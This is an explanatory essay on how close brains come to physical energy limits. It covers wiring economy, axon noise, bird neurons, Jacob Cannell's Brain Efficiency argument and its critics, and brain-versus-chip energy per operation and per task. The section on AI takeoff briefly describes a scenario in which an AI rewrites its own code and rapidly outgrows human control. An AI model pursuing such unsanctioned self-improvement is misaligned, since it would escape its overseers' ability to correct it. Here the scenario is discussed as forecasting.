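The charge that a spike needs is proportional to the area of membrane it crosses, so long axons use more energy as well as more space. The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued in 1899 that saving "wire" explains much of how nerve cells are arranged. The best-known test of this idea uses the roundworm *C. elegans*, most of whose nerve cells sit in 11 clusters along its body. In the 1990s Christopher Cherniak of the University of Maryland had a computer calculate the length of wire for all 39,916,800 possible orders of the clusters, and the worm's actual order needed the least.

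That result holds only for whole clusters. In *Nonoptimal component placement, but short processing paths* (2006), Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag used a computer to move the worm's nerve cells individually and found a layout with 48% less wire. Rearranging 95 areas of the macaque's cortex saved 32%. These savings were possible because both animals have a number of long connections that would not exist if their wiring were as short as possible.

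Long connections shorten a signal's route. In a chain of 100 cells, each linked only to its neighbours, a signal crosses 99 links to get from one end to the other. A single axon joining the two ends doubles the total length of wire, but then no two cells are more than 50 links apart. Every extra link adds delay and another chance for a synapse to fail. When Kaiser and Hilgetag rebuilt the networks using only the shortest possible connections, signals had to cross significantly more links.

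*Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* combines the two goals in one score, a weighted sum of the total wire and the number of steps between every pair of nodes. A computer keeps the nodes in their real positions and rewires them until the score stops improving. The resulting networks have both clusters and hubs, which are nodes with unusually many connections. In the artificial networks described earlier, a penalty on connections alone was enough to produce modules. But the weight given to each goal is adjustable, so Młynarski and colleagues' objection to hand-tuned constraints could also apply to this method.

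### Surfaces instead of lengths

Wiring studies usually treat an axon or dendrite as a line with no thickness. The shortest set of lines that connects given points is called a Steiner graph, and it often includes extra junctions. In a square with sides of length 1, three sides connect the four corners with a total length of 3, and the two diagonals connect them with 2.83. The Steiner graph has two junctions inside the square and a total length of 2.73. Exactly three lines meet at every junction in a Steiner graph, and they lie in one plane at 120° to each other.

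*Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks* (Meng, Piazza and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in January 2026) checked these rules against three-dimensional scans of human and fruit-fly nerve cells, blood vessels, trees, corals and a small plant. Most junctions did join three branches, including 79% of those in the human cells, but a significant number joined four or more. Three-way junctions were usually not flat, and their angles varied widely, with no peak at 120°.

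Meng and colleagues then modelled each branch as a tube with a minimum circumference that merges smoothly into its neighbours, and looked for the shape with the smallest total surface area. This problem is nearly impossible to solve directly, but they found that its equations match ones string theorists had already studied, which describe the surfaces that tiny vibrating strings sweep out as they move.

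In a network that minimises surface area, two three-way junctions merge into one four-way junction when the branches are thick compared with the distances between them. When a side branch is much thinner than the main one, it leaves at a right angle and the main branch continues straight. An older theory, which minimised volume, predicted right angles only as the side branch's width approached zero. The scans fit the surface-area predictions well. In human nerve cells, 18% of junctions with two equally thick branches had the third at a right angle. The human data contained 4,003 of these right-angled branches, and 98% of them ended in a synapse.

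A small surface saves a nerve cell energy as well as material, because carrying a spike takes less charge. But the same geometry appears in corals and trees, which have no spikes. It may therefore come from how branching things grow, with selection making use of economical junctions that growth already produced. The theory also covers only the region around each junction. Over whole networks, the branches were on average 25% longer than the Steiner minimum, and Meng and colleagues suggest that function matters more at that scale. They add that a full account of nerve cells would have to include volume, although their simulations suggest that shapes with minimal surfaces also have close to minimal volumes.

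### How thin an axon can be

A cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 4 kilometres of axon with an average width of 0.3 micrometres. These axons fill about 28% of that volume. If they were 0.1 micrometres wide, they would fill only 3%, and each spike would need a third of the charge.

Noise prevents axons from getting much thinner than that. The channels that let sodium in are single protein molecules, and heat occasionally makes them open at random. In a thick axon, one open channel barely changes the voltage. An axon's resistance to the incoming current is proportional to its width to the power of −1.5, so a channel that raises the voltage by 3 millivolts in an axon 0.3 micrometres wide would raise it by about 16 millivolts in one 0.1 micrometres wide. That can be enough to open neighbouring channels and start a spike even though the cell sent no signal. Castelvecchi concludes in *Faster,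 Smaller, Better* that axons seem to have evolved to be nearly as thin as they can be.

Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin simulated axons in 2005, one ion channel at a time. False spikes appeared more than once every 50 seconds when the axon's width fell to between 0.15 and 0.3 micrometres, according to BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*. Rockefeller University Press' *Axon size matters* reports that their rate then rises exponentially as the axon gets thinner. Below about 0.1 micrometres, false spikes are so common that the axon is useless. The critical widths for rat and squid axons were similar, which suggests that the limit doesn't depend much on the details of the cell.

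The necessary molecules would fit into an axon only 0.06 micrometres wide, but the thinnest spike-carrying axons that anatomists have seen are 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres wide. Noise, not the space the molecules need, therefore sets the minimum width of real axons. As with the sodium measurements, the calculated limit, here the one set by noise, closely matches the real design.

Most axons are thicker than the minimum, partly because thicker axons conduct spikes faster and with more reliable timing. Noise also makes spikes arrive slightly early or late, and this effect is smaller in thicker axons. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* finds that axons wider than 0.5 micrometres conduct spikes reliably. The average cortical axon is thinner than that, so the cortex apparently has less reliable wiring in exchange for wiring that is denser and uses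 less energy.

Whole cells face similar limits. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* models a nerve cell as a single compartment with ion channels like those of the squid. Larger compartments carry more information per second but use more energy per bit. Compartments less than 5 micrometres across fire more than 10 false spikes a second and don't have enough room for the mitochondria needed to power their spikes. Small compartments in real cells may have channels that behave differently, or may not use spikes at all.

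### The smallest brains

Some animals manage with very few nerve cells. The wasp *Megaphragma mymaripenne* is about 0.2 millimetres long, no bigger than some single-celled organisms. The entomologist Alexey Polilov counted about 7,400 nerve cells in its whole nervous system, compared with nearly a million in a honeybee's brain. The wasp can still fly and find the insect eggs in which it lays its own.

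The wasp saves space in a way that larger animals don't. Before it emerges as an adult, nearly all of its nerve cells lose their nuclei, and fewer than 400 keep them. A cell without a nucleus can't make new copies of its genes' instructions, so it can't keep repairing itself for long, but the adult lives for only a few days. Which savings are worthwhile depends on the rest of the animal's life, and a brain that has to last for 80 years couldn't do without nuclei.

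### Birds have cheaper neurons than mammals

A comparison between birds and mammals is harder to reconcile with the middle claim. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that the brains of parrots and songbirds contain on average twice as many nerve cells as primate brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots have brains of 10 to 20 grams, compared with about 400 grams for chimpanzees, yet Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) describes the birds as matching chimpanzees in cognition.

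von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, wanted to know how such small animals can feed so many cells. According to Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals*, they injected 10 pigeons with a radioactive substance that resembles glucose and followed it through the birds' brains with a scanner. They then divided the glucose used per gram by the number of cells per gram from the 2016 study. The result was 1.86 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles of glucose per cell per minute, about a third of the average for mammals. Converted into power, that is about 0.09 billionths of a watt. A human brain that divides 20 watts among 90 billion cells uses 0.22 billionths for each.

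Researchers disagree about whether this needs a special explanation. Kaya von Eugen and Onur Güntürkün, who worked on the study, think the difference is too large to come from the cells' smaller size alone. Birds' warmer bodies may contribute, since *A short natural history of mental time travels* notes that higher temperatures reduce the energy that spikes use. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University who worked on the 2016 count, told Scientific American that the difference is "exactly the math you'd expect" from how densely birds pack their cells. Her view fits the measurements per gram. Pigeon brain used 27 micromoles of glucose per 100 grams per minute and human cortex uses about 40, so the two tissues use broadly similar amounts of fuel, but the bird tissue has more cells in each gram.

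Either explanation counts against the idea that mammals' brains are near the best that cells allow. Birds use the same basic materials, and a saving of two-thirds per cell is far too large for genetic drift to override selection. Mammals are more likely to be on a lower local peak, where no small change would turn their cells and layouts into a bird's.

This argument assumes that a bird's nerve cell does as much work as a mammal's. If it has fewer synapses or handles less information, counting cells overstates what the bird's brain can do. The energy measurements also come from pigeons, not from the crows and parrots with the most impressive abilities. No bird has a brain anywhere near as large as a human's, and the bird design might work less well when signals have to travel 10 centimetres instead of one. For small brains, though, the evidence that mammals could do better is strong.

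### The price of a larger human brain

Among mammals, the energy used per nerve cell hardly depends on brain size. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that it varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. A brain with twice as many nerve cells therefore needs about twice as much energy. Larger brains tend to have larger cells, which need more charge for each spike, so these cells presumably have to save energy in other ways, such as firing less often.

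How much energy extra cells use depends heavily on where they are. According to *From fossils to mind*, the human cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's cells but uses only 10% of its energy, while the cortex has about 20% of the cells and uses nearly 60% of the energy. By these figures, a billion cells use roughly 0.7 watts in the cortex and about 0.03 watts in the cerebellum. Humans have about 16 billion cortical cells, the most recorded in any mammal. Elephants and whales have fewer despite their heavier brains, according to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*.

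The average brain volume in our genus rose from about 600 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis* to 1,350 in people today. If the brain's power use rose in proportion, the enlargement added about 11 watts, or 230 kilocalories a day. An adult can get that much from a few handfuls of nuts. Meeting the brain's needs is harder for young children, because their brains take more than 60% of the energy the body uses at rest while connections are forming fastest, and other people have to supply most of that food.

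The same pressure may have limited brains in other animals. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, from November 2025, tested the expensive brain hypothesis across classes of vertebrates. Species with warmer bodies had larger brains, and the relation was statistically significant in birds, mammals and the group that includes sharks. Having large young isn't enough for a species to evolve a large brain, since two groups of fish with unusually large young, hagfishes and coelacanths, have small brains.

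The space needed for wiring also grows faster than the brain. Doubling a brain's volume makes it 26% wider, so signals that cross it must travel 26% further. The speed of a bare axon rises only with the square root of its width, so the axon has to be 59% wider to keep the delay the same. It then has twice as much membrane to charge with every spike and takes up 3.2 times as much space, in a brain only twice as large. Myelin reduces the problem because the speed of an insulated axon rises in direct proportion to its width, so the axon needs to be only 26% wider and takes up twice the space. But if the larger brain also has twice as many of these axons, they fill four times the volume. The brain must then be larger still, have slower signals, or connect a smaller share of its distant cells.

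## Whether the whole brain is near a physical limit: Cannell and his critics

Biologists can compare a spike, an axon or a layout with its own minimum, but a brain made of efficient parts could still work inefficiently as a whole. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell tried to calculate the least power a machine of the brain's size would need to send the same signals and do the same work at its synapses.

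### The argument in three steps

The first step sets the energy of a reliable bit from exp(−E/kT), the chance that heat carries it over a barrier of height E. With a barrier equal to the Landauer limit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), the chance is one half and the bit is useless. With 0.1 eV it is about 2%, and with 1 eV it is less than 1 in 10¹⁶. Cannell therefore takes 1 eV, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, as the practical minimum for a reliable bit, more than 50 times the Landauer limit. (He gives an error rate of 10⁻²⁵ for 1 eV. By this formula that takes about 1.5 eV, which hardly affects the argument.)

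The second step applies this minimum to wires. Cannell pictures a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron at this energy. Each tile copies the bit from its neighbour and erases the one it held before, which takes about 1 eV. A millimetre of wire has about a million tiles, so sending a bit that far takes on the order of 100 femtojoules (fJ, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules). With 0.1 eV per tile and complex error correction, it takes about 10 fJ. Wires on real chips use about 10 to 100 fJ, which matches these estimates. Cannell assumes that the brain's axons and dendrites carry 10 bits a second, and his figures imply a total length of about a billion metres. The wiring then needs about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals are less reliable.

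In the third step, Cannell treats each synaptic event as a multiplication of the incoming signal by the strength of the synapse, with a precision of about 8 bits. An analog signal that precise needs about 100,000 charge carriers. At 0.1 eV per carrier, each event uses 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ events a second use 0.16 to 1.6 watts.

By this calculation, wires and synapses together need about 0.3 to 2.6 watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts and concludes that it is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size. The calculation leaves out the mind's learned software.

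Cannell's estimate depends heavily on synapses having 8 bits of precision. He cites measurements from the hippocampus that give an average of about 5 bits, and each bit fewer cuts the number of carriers needed to a quarter, so a 5-bit synapse could work with 1/64 as many. He answers that a minority of very precise synapses accounts for most of the total. He also notes that about 100,000 ions cross the membrane in a typical event, as the calculation predicts. But that measurement would also fit a 5-bit synapse that wasted nearly all its ions.

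The limit applies to a machine of the brain's size, because a smaller machine would have shorter wires and use less energy. Cannell argues that heat prevents the brain from shrinking much. He assumes that the brain gives off 10 watts through 0.01 square metres of surface, which would bring it to about 90°C without cooling. However, a smooth ball with the brain's volume has about five times that surface, and if it gave off 10 watts in empty space, its temperature would settle well below freezing. Critics also pointed out that blood carries heat away from the brain. Cannell replied that he had meant the temperature without cooling, and that this part was not one of his core claims.

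### Ions, barriers and multipliers

Cannell's physics got its closest examination in 2023, when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. In the discussion, Yudkowsky applied his objection about ion pumping to synapses. To pass on one spike, a synapse releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules, and thousands of ions flow into the receiving cell. He therefore thought total energy use anywhere near the minimum failed a basic sanity check.

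Cannell replied that a synapse not only passes on a bit but also stores a weight, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts the weight with experience. A digital circuit that did all this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using at least 1 eV. Yudkowsky answered that this still didn't explain why the work requires so many molecules.

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil challenged all three steps in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). The first objection is that, although a bit needs a high energy barrier to be reliable, a machine can recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit. Jun and colleagues' feedback trap had already shown this on a small scale. Cannell replied that conventional computers lose all of this energy. He quoted the reversible-computing engineer Michael Frank, who had written that any reliable irreversible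 device must dissipate about 1 eV per operation.

DaemonicSigil then simulated an erasure that used energy on the order of kT and almost always succeeded. Cannell thought DaemonicSigil had confused an average over many bits with the reliable erasure of one. DaemonicSigil answered that only the energy was an average, and that the chance of success in each erasure approached 100%. DaemonicSigil published the simulation as *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, and Frank later commented that the quoted figure was for conventional designs, which throw the signal energy away. More complicated methods can get closer to kT ln 2, but they take longer, and their control equipment may use substantial energy. DaemonicSigil is therefore right about the physics, though Cannell's claim holds for chips as engineers now build them.

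The second objection is that moving a bit has no minimum energy. Cannell accepts this for light and for superconductors, but doubts that either can replace the short wires inside a chip. Light has about 1,000 times the wavelength of an electron, so optical parts are bulky. An advanced optical link he cites used 5,000 fJ per bit, which is less than ordinary wire uses only over distances beyond about 5 centimetres. Superconductors must be kept cold. DaemonicSigil answers that these are engineering difficulties, which an inventor might overcome, whereas a thermodynamic limit would apply to every future machine.

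Finally, multiplication can also be digital. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases 16 bits, which takes at least 0.3 eV. Cannell's analog multiplication takes 10,000 eV, about 30,000 times as much. He replied that a real digital multiplier contains a great many switches and wires, each of which loses about 1 eV. That is true of known designs. Like the bound on a chess move, the 0.3 eV minimum depends only on the input and output, so it can't be used to work out how to build a better multiplier.

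In response, Cannell said he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. This narrower claim gives little support to the strong claim.

### Tiles or ordinary wires

The tile model is doubtful even for conventional machines. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes argues that a wire is not a chain of separate bits. If a transistor takes 0.1 nanoseconds to raise the voltage at one end of a 0.1-millimetre wire, the change, travelling at half the speed of light, crosses the wire in less than a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises everywhere at once. Neighbouring parts of the wire never hold different values, so no states merge and the Landauer limit doesn't apply to each part.

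The energy a wire loses is proportional to its capacitance and to the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, because heat pushes electrons over lower barriers. A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to keep its signal well above the noise. Chips run their wires at the transistors' voltage, so the wires use about 500,000 times as much energy as necessary, which Byrnes rounds to six orders of magnitude.

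To close this gap, engineers would need a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, or a new kind of switch that works at around a millivolt. Byrnes thinks some of these ideas are physically sound, and a few have worked in the laboratory, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

Cannell's main reply is that the tile model fits real wires too well to be wrong. One electron per volt for every 1.23 nanometres of wire corresponds to a capacitance of 0.13 picofarads per millimetre, and a simple textbook model of a wire gives almost the same value. Byrnes considers the match a coincidence. Transistors fix the voltage at around half a volt, and a wire's capacitance per millimetre doesn't vary much, so the wire energy on any conventional chip is close to Cannell's figure.

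Cannell also points out that axons and chip wires use similar energy per bit, although they are made of very different materials. He takes this as evidence that evolution and engineers have reached the same frontier. Ordinary capacitance may explain the similarity instead. An axon 0.3 micrometres wide has a capacitance of about 9.4 picofarads per millimetre, nearly 50 times that of a typical chip wire, but its signal is 0.1 volts instead of 1. Capacitance times voltage squared is 94 fJ per millimetre for the axon and 200 fJ for the wire. The axon's higher capacitance and lower voltage nearly cancel, and neither depends on nanometre tiles.

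Myelinated axons fit the model badly. Cannell estimates that they use about 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 0.03 eV per tile. By his error formula, a tile with so little energy would get the bit wrong about 30% of the time, yet spikes still arrive after crossing millions of such tiles. For larger metal wires, he later used longer tiles, based on the distance an electron travels between collisions, which is about 40 nanometres in copper. A tile length that changes to suit the wire is the kind of hand-tuned constraint that Młynarski and colleagues warned about.

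One reader checked the engineering papers Cannell took the model from. Those papers describe switches packed as tightly as possible, each with an output that has to reach about four nearby inputs. For long wires, they use the ordinary capacitance formula. Cannell then called his use of the word "fundamental" regrettable and restated the claim as a trade-off between size, speed and energy for nanometre-scale wires.

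### A coaxial cable below the limit

Ege Erdil, another participant, wondered whether a real cable could beat the tile model, though he doubted it. A physicist in nanoelectronics who writes as spxtr worked out the answer for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable:

1. At a frequency of 5 gigahertz, the cable weakens a signal by 10.9 decibels, so a fraction 10^(−1.09), or 8.1%, reaches the far end. If 1 watt goes in, 0.081 watts come out and 0.919 watts turn into heat.
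2. The cable's thermal noise is kT times the bandwidth. At 370 kelvin and 5 gigahertz, this is 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ watts.
3. Shannon's formula gives the highest possible data rate as the bandwidth times log₂(1 + signal/noise). The signal is about 3 billion times the noise, so the rate is 5 × 10⁹ × 31.6, or 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits a second.
4. Dividing the heat by the data rate and by the length of 100,000 millimetres gives 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre.

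In the original calculation, spxtr used an output of 0.094 watts instead of 0.081 and got about 0.05 fJ. With either figure, the cable's loss is less than a hundredth of Cannell's 10 fJ.

Erdil showed that the cable is even more efficient at lower power. As the power approaches zero, so does the data rate, but the heat per bit falls to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for the whole 100 metres, only about 11 times the Landauer limit at this temperature. A chain of nanometre tiles of the same length would need 1 eV for each of its 100 billion tiles.

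Cannell replied that commercial copper links use 1 to 5 fJ per bit per millimetre, but spxtr pointed out that those figures include the electronics at each end. Cannell had also said he would change his mind if someone found an ordinary wire measured at clearly less than 2 fJ. The calculation doesn't quite meet that test, because it gives the cable's best possible performance rather than a measured one. But it uses well-tested equations, and it makes a universal minimum energy for each nanometre of wire very hard to defend.

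Cannell's better reply is that coaxial cables are far too thick for a brain or a chip. But in theory, thin wires can beat the limit too. Byrnes calculated that a wire one nanometre wide, inside a grounded tube ten times as wide, would use 0.0012 fJ per millimetre to signal at 10 millivolts. No ordinary transistor could switch at that voltage, so Cannell's figure may still describe what today's chip technology can do.

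In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Oldenziel named Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes as the winners and gave them $150 each, partly funded by Cannell. The prizes were for contributing new technical arguments, not for being right. Oldenziel, a layman in this field, had once found Cannell's case convincing enough to give a talk on it. After the contest, Oldenziel was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid, but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

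### What counts as an operation

Even if everyone agreed about wires, they could still disagree widely about how efficient the brain is. At 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, each event uses about 7 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. By contrast, Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate that the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. At that rate, the power it uses for computing and communication is 1.26 times the Landauer limit, which gives their estimate of 79% efficiency.

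The table applies four ways of counting to the same 20-watt brain. The first three rows assume 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. With 10¹⁴, their gaps would be ten times as large.

| What the brain is assumed to do | Minimum power | Actual power relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit per synaptic event | 0.000003 watts | 7 million times |
| Erase 16 bits per event, as in a digital 8-bit multiplication | 0.00005 watts | 400,000 times |
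| Do one of Cannell's analog multiplications per event | 1.6 watts | 12 times |
| Do 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, as Ma and Guo assume | 2.4 watts | 8 times |

Ma and Guo's rate is more than 6,000 operations per synaptic event. Their limit of 2.37 watts corresponds to 128 erased bits per operation, the length of two double-precision numbers. Nothing suggests that nerve cells do 64-bit arithmetic, and Ma and Guo say that their model brain is not well suited to such operations. If the operations used 8-bit numbers, the efficiency would fall from 79% to about 10%. Their second way of converting spikes into operations gives a lower rate and an efficiency of about 22%.

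Ma and Guo treat the close match as support for their model because they expect evolution to have brought the brain near its limit. Their argument is therefore circular as evidence for the middle claim. It also conflicts with Cannell's version, because at his 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per multiplication, a brain that did as many operations as they suppose would need about 10,000 watts.

In the comments on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a reader called Max objects to comparing synaptic events with a computer's operations at all. If a chip does a million multiplications a second, you can give it any million pairs of numbers and get the answers back, but you can't do that with a million synapses. During the contest, a commenter made the same point with a box of gas. Simulating the gas might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but that doesn't mean the gas is doing that many.

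Cannell replied that engineers count a chip's operations even when a badly written program wastes most of them. On his view, how well a brain uses its synapses is a separate question about its circuits and software. This is a reasonable way to rate hardware, but it can't show that a brain thinks efficiently. If half of the brain's synaptic events contributed nothing to behaviour, Cannell would still count them all as useful work. His evidence on circuits is mainly that people recognise images in few steps and that artificial networks trained on images develop features like those of the visual cortex. That suggests brains and artificial networks have found similar solutions, but those solutions could be far from the best.

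### From brain efficiency to AI takeoff

Cannell worked on the limit because it affects how far chips could improve after matching a brain. He estimates that a millionfold gap between the brain and the limit would leave room for perhaps two decades of progress. AI systems that helped design their successors might make that progress much faster, in what forecasters call a hard takeoff. Cannell thinks the gap is small, so he expects a slower takeoff.

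This inference requires energy to be scarce, and for AI it mostly isn't. Byrnes imagines a server that matches a person but uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain. It would use 20 kilowatts, which would cost $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, well below the minimum wage where he lives. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell himself says human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use.

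Cannell replied to Byrnes that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of power, enough for 250 million such servers if they used all of it. He also agreed that the supply of chips was a much tighter limit at the time. But 250 million machines with human abilities could change the world greatly, especially if some thought faster than people. When another commenter asked about millions of human-level AIs thinking 1,000 times as fast as a person, Cannell agreed that they would be transformative.

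The inference also leaves out software. One participant pointed out that some scientists achieve perhaps 100 times as much as others with brains that use about the same power. Limits on energy per operation can't explain that difference. Better algorithms have also improved artificial networks. If algorithms keep improving by about 200% a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten reported, the same amount of computation will achieve more than 700 times as much after six years, even if chips don't improve.

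Cannell expects less from software because he thinks evolution should have optimised the brain's wiring and learning rules as well as its cells, having shaped them all over the same period. He calls this argument softer and less quantitative than the one about hardware, and he relies partly on his record of predicting that larger networks would succeed. The argument is also weaker because a better way of learning, unlike a thinner axon, might need many changes at once.

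In the discussion of *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell said he was arguing against a narrower scenario, in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code on ordinary chips, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient and then builds powerful nanotechnology. He expected rapid but mostly continuous progress, leading to a technological singularity around 2048. A limit on conventional hardware would make some routes to a sudden jump less likely, but an AI could still improve its algorithms or run on more chips.

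Cannell pointed out to Byrnes that energy efficiency matters more for robots than for data centres. A data centre can draw extra power from the grid, but a mobile robot, like an animal, has to carry its energy supply.

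## Brains and chips compared

Whether the AI systems of 2026 use more energy than a brain depends on the unit of comparison: one arithmetic operation, one finished task, or everything a system has learned.

### Energy per operation

According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its new Rubin chips can do up to 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 × 10²¹ on 4-bit numbers. That is about 630 fJ per 16-bit operation and 71 fJ per 4-bit operation, including cooling. Dividing the brain's power by its rate of synaptic events gave 20 to 200 fJ per event. The energy of a 4-bit operation therefore falls within the brain's range, while a 16-bit operation takes 3 to 30 times as much energy as a synaptic event.

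*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimated that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips it compared fell below even the lower figure, and Olin-Ammentorp thought the gap might close over the next decade. Rubin's peak rate of 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule is already within the brain's estimated range, sooner than some people expected.

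Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips has doubled about every two years, which would be a 32-fold gain in a decade. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* puts the gain since 2016 at about 150-fold. Much of the difference probably comes from using less precise numbers. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), NVIDIA's H100 chip can do 67 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, while the later B300 can do only about 1.2 trillion. The B300's designers gave the space to low-precision circuits instead.

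Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum energy efficiency of conventional digital chips. They assumed that a 4-bit operation must switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors, at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules each, and charge the same number of short wires at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Drawing values at random from such ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 0.2 fJ per operation, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. They calculated that this was about 200 times as efficient as the H100.

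Rubin would have to be about 340 times more energy-efficient to reach that estimate, counting the whole data centre's power. Graphics processors (GPUs) use about 40% of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the chips alone would have to become about 130 times more efficient. If their efficiency doubled every two years, that would take 14 years. An operation would then use 100 to 1,000 times less energy than a synaptic event. The estimate leaves out reversible, analog and optical circuits, and chips that compute inside their memory, so machines that use these might do better.

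A synaptic event and an arithmetic operation are different amounts of work, but these ratios treat them as equal. Even the simplest model of a synapse requires two operations as chipmakers count them, a multiplication and an addition, and a real synapse's effect also depends on timing. Counting events can also leave out work that a chip would have to do. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive one spike a second handles 10¹⁴ events a second. A chip that updated all those synapses a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10¹⁷ multiplications a second.

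Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, avoids this problem by estimating how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and used a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The table shows the power a Rubin data centre would need at each rate if it ran at peak efficiency.

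| Operations a second needed to match a brain | Power with 16-bit numbers | Power with 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 watts | 0.7 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 630 watts | 71 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 63,000 watts | 7,100 watts |

The chips already need less than the brain's 20 watts at the low end of the range, but hundreds or thousands of times as much at the high end. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* cites a far higher estimate, based on a detailed simulation of a mouse brain, that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. That estimate is for copying the biology, and a machine might think just as well without copying it.

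### Energy per task

Comparing finished tasks avoids the question of what counts as an operation. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the electricity Google used to answer prompts to its Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 20-watt brain for 43 seconds. This figure includes idle standby machines and cooling, but not training. A year earlier it was 33 times as high, enough to run the brain for about 24 minutes. Better models accounted for a 23-fold reduction, and busier machines for most of the rest.

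A person speaking for a minute says about 200 words, and their brain uses 0.33 Wh. Brains and data centres therefore use roughly the same amount of energy for short answers.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, use far more. In The Climate Brink, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the energy used in eight weeks of his own work with a coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model. These calls processed 3.2 billion tokens and used about 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. About 96% of the tokens were earlier material that the agent reread at each step.

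*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published energy estimates and adjusted them to count the same parts of a data centre. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the power of a whole server while a 27-billion-parameter model worked on one task at a time. The tasks were problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, and SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The table converts all these figures into the time a brain or a whole body could run on the same energy, taking the body's power as 100 watts.

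| Task | Energy | Brain time | Whole-body time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Answer from a reasoning model (Bahi) | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One AIME problem (Luo and colleagues) | 87 Wh | 4.4 hours | 52 minutes |
| One coding-agent task (Bahi) | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| One SWE-bench bug (Luo and colleagues) | 830 Wh | 42 hours | 8.3 hours |
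| Hausfather's average day with an agent | 3,000 Wh | 6 days | 30 hours |

Hausfather's average prompt also used about 150 Wh, but this doesn't independently confirm Bahi's figure, because Bahi's agent estimates come from Hausfather and one other analyst.

In an eight-hour working day, a person's brain uses about 160 Wh and the whole body about 800 Wh. One agent task therefore uses about as much energy as a brain does in a working day. Hausfather's average day with the agent used as much as 19 brains, or nearly four whole bodies, use in a working day.

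Whether the agent is less efficient than a person depends on how much work it gets done. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* assumes that an agent needs about 10 million tokens to do what a person does in eight hours. At Hausfather's rate of energy use, that is 530 Wh, about three times what the brain uses in that time but only two-thirds of what the whole body uses. The essay originally assumed 140 million tokens, which would raise the energy 14-fold, so the estimate is weak evidence for which is more efficient.

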